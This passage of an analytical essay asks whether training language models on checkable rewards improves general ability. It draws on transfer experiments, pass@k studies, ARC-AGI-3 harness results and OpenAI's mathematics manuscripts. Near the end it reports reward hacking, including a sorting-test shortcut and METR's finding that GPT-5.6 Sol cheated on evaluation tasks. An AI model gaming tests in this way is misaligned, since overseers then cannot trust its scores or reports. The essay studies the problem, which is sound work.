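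The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If each attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight attempts will be right. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, that falls to less than 1%, and a network with random parameters would almost never produce a correct answer. In practice, pretraining supplies the early successes, so the new reasoning version depends on the prediction version.

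Mathematics and code suit this training because answers are often easy to check. Many mathematical problems have a single number as the answer, and a program can run code on test cases. Full proofs are harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level problems that require complete arguments in specialised fields, where correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A checker that tests only the final answer also gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. No program can reliably check whether a history essay is insightful or a research question is worth asking.

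### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 public models that developers had trained further for reasoning. Most models that had improved at mathematics had not improved correspondingly at other tasks. The models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment on one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

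The team trained copies of the model only on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, after the team removed those with wrong answers. Another copy wrote its own solutions and received rewards for correct answers. The table gives both copies' scores on ten of the twelve tests, in percent.

| Test | What it asks | Before | Imitation | Rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
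| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics, mostly easier | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Reasoning about actions and plans | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
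| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained with rewards improved on every test, although all its training problems were mathematical. The copy trained by imitation became nearly as good at mathematics but much worse at following instructions and answering ordinary questions.

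Huan and colleagues think training with rewards did less damage because the model learned from its own attempts, so its writing changed little. When asked for a resignation email, the rewarded model wrote only 14 tokens that differed from the original model's first choice. The model trained by imitation wrote 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long calculation.

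The experiment is good evidence that training on mathematics need not harm other abilities, but weaker evidence that it builds them. Huan and colleagues measure spread with a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on other tests as a percentage of the average relative gain in mathematics. The scores in the paper give the rewarded model an index of about 84 for other kinds of reasoning and 29 for tasks that need little reasoning. Without ACPBench and CoQA, two tests with very low starting scores, the figures fall to about 15 and 5.

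The gain on ACPBench may also have little to do with planning. Both copies' scores rose from about 11% to over 65%, even though one copy got worse at several other tasks. A base model has never learned to answer questions in a set format, and Yue and colleagues note that such models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses unless the prompt contains examples. Training on any kind of question might fix that. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are better evidence that the training spread to other tasks, but both subjects are close to mathematics. The gain on medical questions was less than three points.

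### New abilities or better odds

Yue and colleagues asked whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They compared base models with trained versions by *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

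The comparison can give different results for small and large k, for example when training greatly improves a model's chances on one problem but removes its small chance on another.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

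The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems that the original model could solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

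The base model could have reached right answers by luck, so the team read its reasoning on the hardest problems in one set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 it had solved, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. On problems from a harder competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. In contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger one let it solve problems that it had previously failed to solve with any number of attempts the team tested.

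The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, and they received little training by the standards of the leading companies. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can take a model beyond its base model. This is plausible because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts at a hard problem gets almost no rewards for it, but practice on easier problems might raise that chance to one in a hundred, which would give the model enough rewards to learn from.

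The difference between gaining new abilities and succeeding more often also matters less as tasks get longer. Suppose a base model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, independently, and training raises this to 99%. On a task of 50 steps, the chance of complete success rises from 0.5% to 61%. Someone with a reliable checker could match that by giving the base model about 180 attempts. On a task of 500 steps, the trained model succeeds about once in 150 attempts and the base model about once in 10²³, so no feasible number of attempts would let the base model match it. Even if training only made familiar steps more reliable, it would give the model an ability that it lacked in practice.

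Repeated attempts also help only when the results are easy to check. A manager can't try 256 business plans the way a mathematician can test 256 proposed values for an unknown number.

### A saturated benchmark and an unfamiliar game

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The score is strong evidence for the improvement premise, because these problems are difficult even for specialists. It is weaker evidence for transfer, because the training rewards solving problems with checkable answers.

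ARC-AGI-3 is further from mathematics. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, calibrated it with about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

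The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model and controls what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

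| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The best run with OpenAI's harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that same harness, which is still an eightfold increase over Sol.

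OpenAI had found the same effect with Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the score without changing the model. The developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with its official 30.16%.

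So both of Astra's scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The harness contained no solutions to the games, and Astra had to work out the rules for itself, but Astra needed somewhere to keep what it had learned. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play worse, and nobody would take that as the person's true level. ARC Prize treats one harness as a way to compare models under equal conditions and the other as a way to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

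The result is evidence of transfer. With OpenAI's harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't succeeding by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. In its notes from the Standard harness, Astra also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, as a mathematician might. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, in which case its abilities transferred less far than they appear to have. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

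### The mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its unreleased models. They covered 372 groups of related results, including claimed solutions to problems that had been open for decades. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computation in ChatGPT Pro.

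If these results hold up, the model can not only answer questions with known answers but also produce long arguments when there are no existing ones to copy. Its ability would then have spread from one kind of mathematics to a much harder kind, so it matters how many of the results people have verified.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician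 at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

A correct proof can also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Michael Douglas of Harvard was far more impressed and said the release began a new era for mathematics.

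The model's success rate is unclear. If each of the 372 groups answered one of the 4,000 problems, the rate would be about 9%. But OpenAI chose which results to publish and has not released the list of problems the model failed to solve, though Sutherland and others have asked for it. Without that list, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model succeeds across mathematics or mainly on certain kinds of question.

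Claims of novelty also need checking. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Solving an open problem by combining recent ideas is still an achievement, and human mathematicians often do it, but it is different from inventing the ideas.

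Even a Lean proof leaves something for people to check, because a computer can certify an argument that nobody has yet read and understood. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

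On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, which outsiders can check to very different degrees. It released a proof in pure mathematics for anyone to examine, and a Lean proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computer scientists widely believed this hypothesis, which implies that certain problems have no fast solution. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are among the experts who will examine and explain the Lean proof. The third result concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI has given its 1,147-page proof only to a committee of physicists, so the result is weak evidence for now.

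These results make it hard to argue that training on checkable answers improves only exam performance. But they all come from mathematics and closely related fields, where standards of correctness are clearer than almost anywhere else. If OpenAI used Lean to supply rewards during training, even research-level proofs would be the kind of task that the training rewarded directly.

### Work without an answer key

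AI research is a better test of spread because much of it involves the same coding skills, but its central questions have no known answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The papers were unpublished, so AI agents could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers gave agents the main question of each paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computation, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

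The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves, and the authors rejected both pieces of work. The agents could see whether their code ran and keep working until it did, but they had no comparable signal about whether an experiment was worth running or what its result meant.

This fits the view that ability spreads easily to tasks with clear feedback and poorly to others, but two papers are a small sample. The graders had also answered the questions themselves and may have undervalued a different approach. The study appeared in July, before OpenAI released Astra, so it can't show what the newest systems would do. The contrast with the mathematics manuscripts also doesn't prove that open-ended research is harder for these systems, because the agents and OpenAI's internal model were different systems, and OpenAI could choose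 its best results from thousands of problems.

When the checker has flaws, a high score may not reflect the intended ability at all. If a test checks a sorting program on only three lists, a program that stores the three correct outputs passes without being able to sort. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes, so it can teach such tricks as readily as the real skill.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains how much the scoring of those attempts affected the estimate.

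| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

The higher figure is nearly seven working weeks, 24 times the lower one. Discarding the attempts would have removed data from some of METR's most informative tasks. METR usually counts them as failures, which may understate what Sol can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. The resulting figure is also beyond the range where METR considers its tests reliable, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

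METR's result limits what anyone can infer from a rising score. An increase from 11 hours to 270 would look like a large gain in general ability, but here the whole difference comes from a decision about what counts as doing the task. The result doesn't establish that training with verifiable rewards caused the cheating.

### Which part deserves the credit

OpenAI describes Astra as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, Astra also had a harness to manage its memory and could compute for a long time before each move. Its success therefore can't confirm that enlarging a single narrow system would be enough for general intelligence.

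It is hard to divide the credit for a model's performance between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose a model with pretraining alone solves 10% of some set of problems. Reinforcement learning alone solves none, because an untrained network never finds a correct answer to reward. The two together solve 60%. Adding reinforcement learning to pretraining gains 50 points, while removing pretraining from the combination loses all 60. These contributions add up to 110 points, although there are only 60 to share, because the 50 points that require both kinds of training are counted twice. Those 50 points can't be credited to either one alone.

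Researchers can still change one part and leave the others alone to see what happens. Yue and colleagues could do this because the developers had published the base models as well as the trained ones. Their results suggest that, at least in smaller models, much of the reasoning was already present after pretraining on text about nearly everything. Any spread from mathematics to other subjects might therefore be due more to the breadth of that text than to anything general in mathematics. ARC Prize's comparisons all use the finished model and vary only the harness and the reasoning effort, so they can't separate the effect of Astra's pretraining from that of its later training.

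Defenders of scaling reply that each added part was simple and got better with more computation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can be described in four steps, and two settings were enough to triple Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum, though it did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. Nobody had to write down common sense by hand, as Cyc's engineers did, or discover the rules of thought. On this view, the enthusiasts were right that what matters is finding a simple method and giving it more resources, and wrong only in supposing that one method would be enough.

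That is a reasonable defence of scaling as a research strategy, and the record since 2020 supports it. But it replaces a forecast about a known method, that enlarging this system will produce general intelligence, with the claim that enlarging simple systems and adding new simple parts when the old ones stop helping will produce it. The new claim also depends on people finding the right parts in time, which nobody can predict from a curve of loss against computation. Early machine translation researchers could have defended themselves in the same way, since the methods that eventually worked were also fairly simple and improved with scale.

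Prediction and training on verifiable rewards also scale differently. Web text covers almost every subject, so a larger predictor gets some practice at nearly all of them. Verifiable rewards cover only tasks with a checker, and more computation doesn't create new checkers. Developers can build them, as mathematicians and programmers did with Lean, but they must decide what counts as success for each one.

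A more direct test of transfer would extend Huan and colleagues' experiment. Developers could take a large pretrained model, train one copy only on mathematics and code, and give that copy and the original the same tools and harness. Human experts could then compare their performance on work such as legal analysis or planning an experiment. The original would first need a little training in how to answer questions, so that the experts don't mistake better formatting for better reasoning. The difference in performance would show how far the effects of narrow training had spread in that model, and repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether the spread grows with scale.
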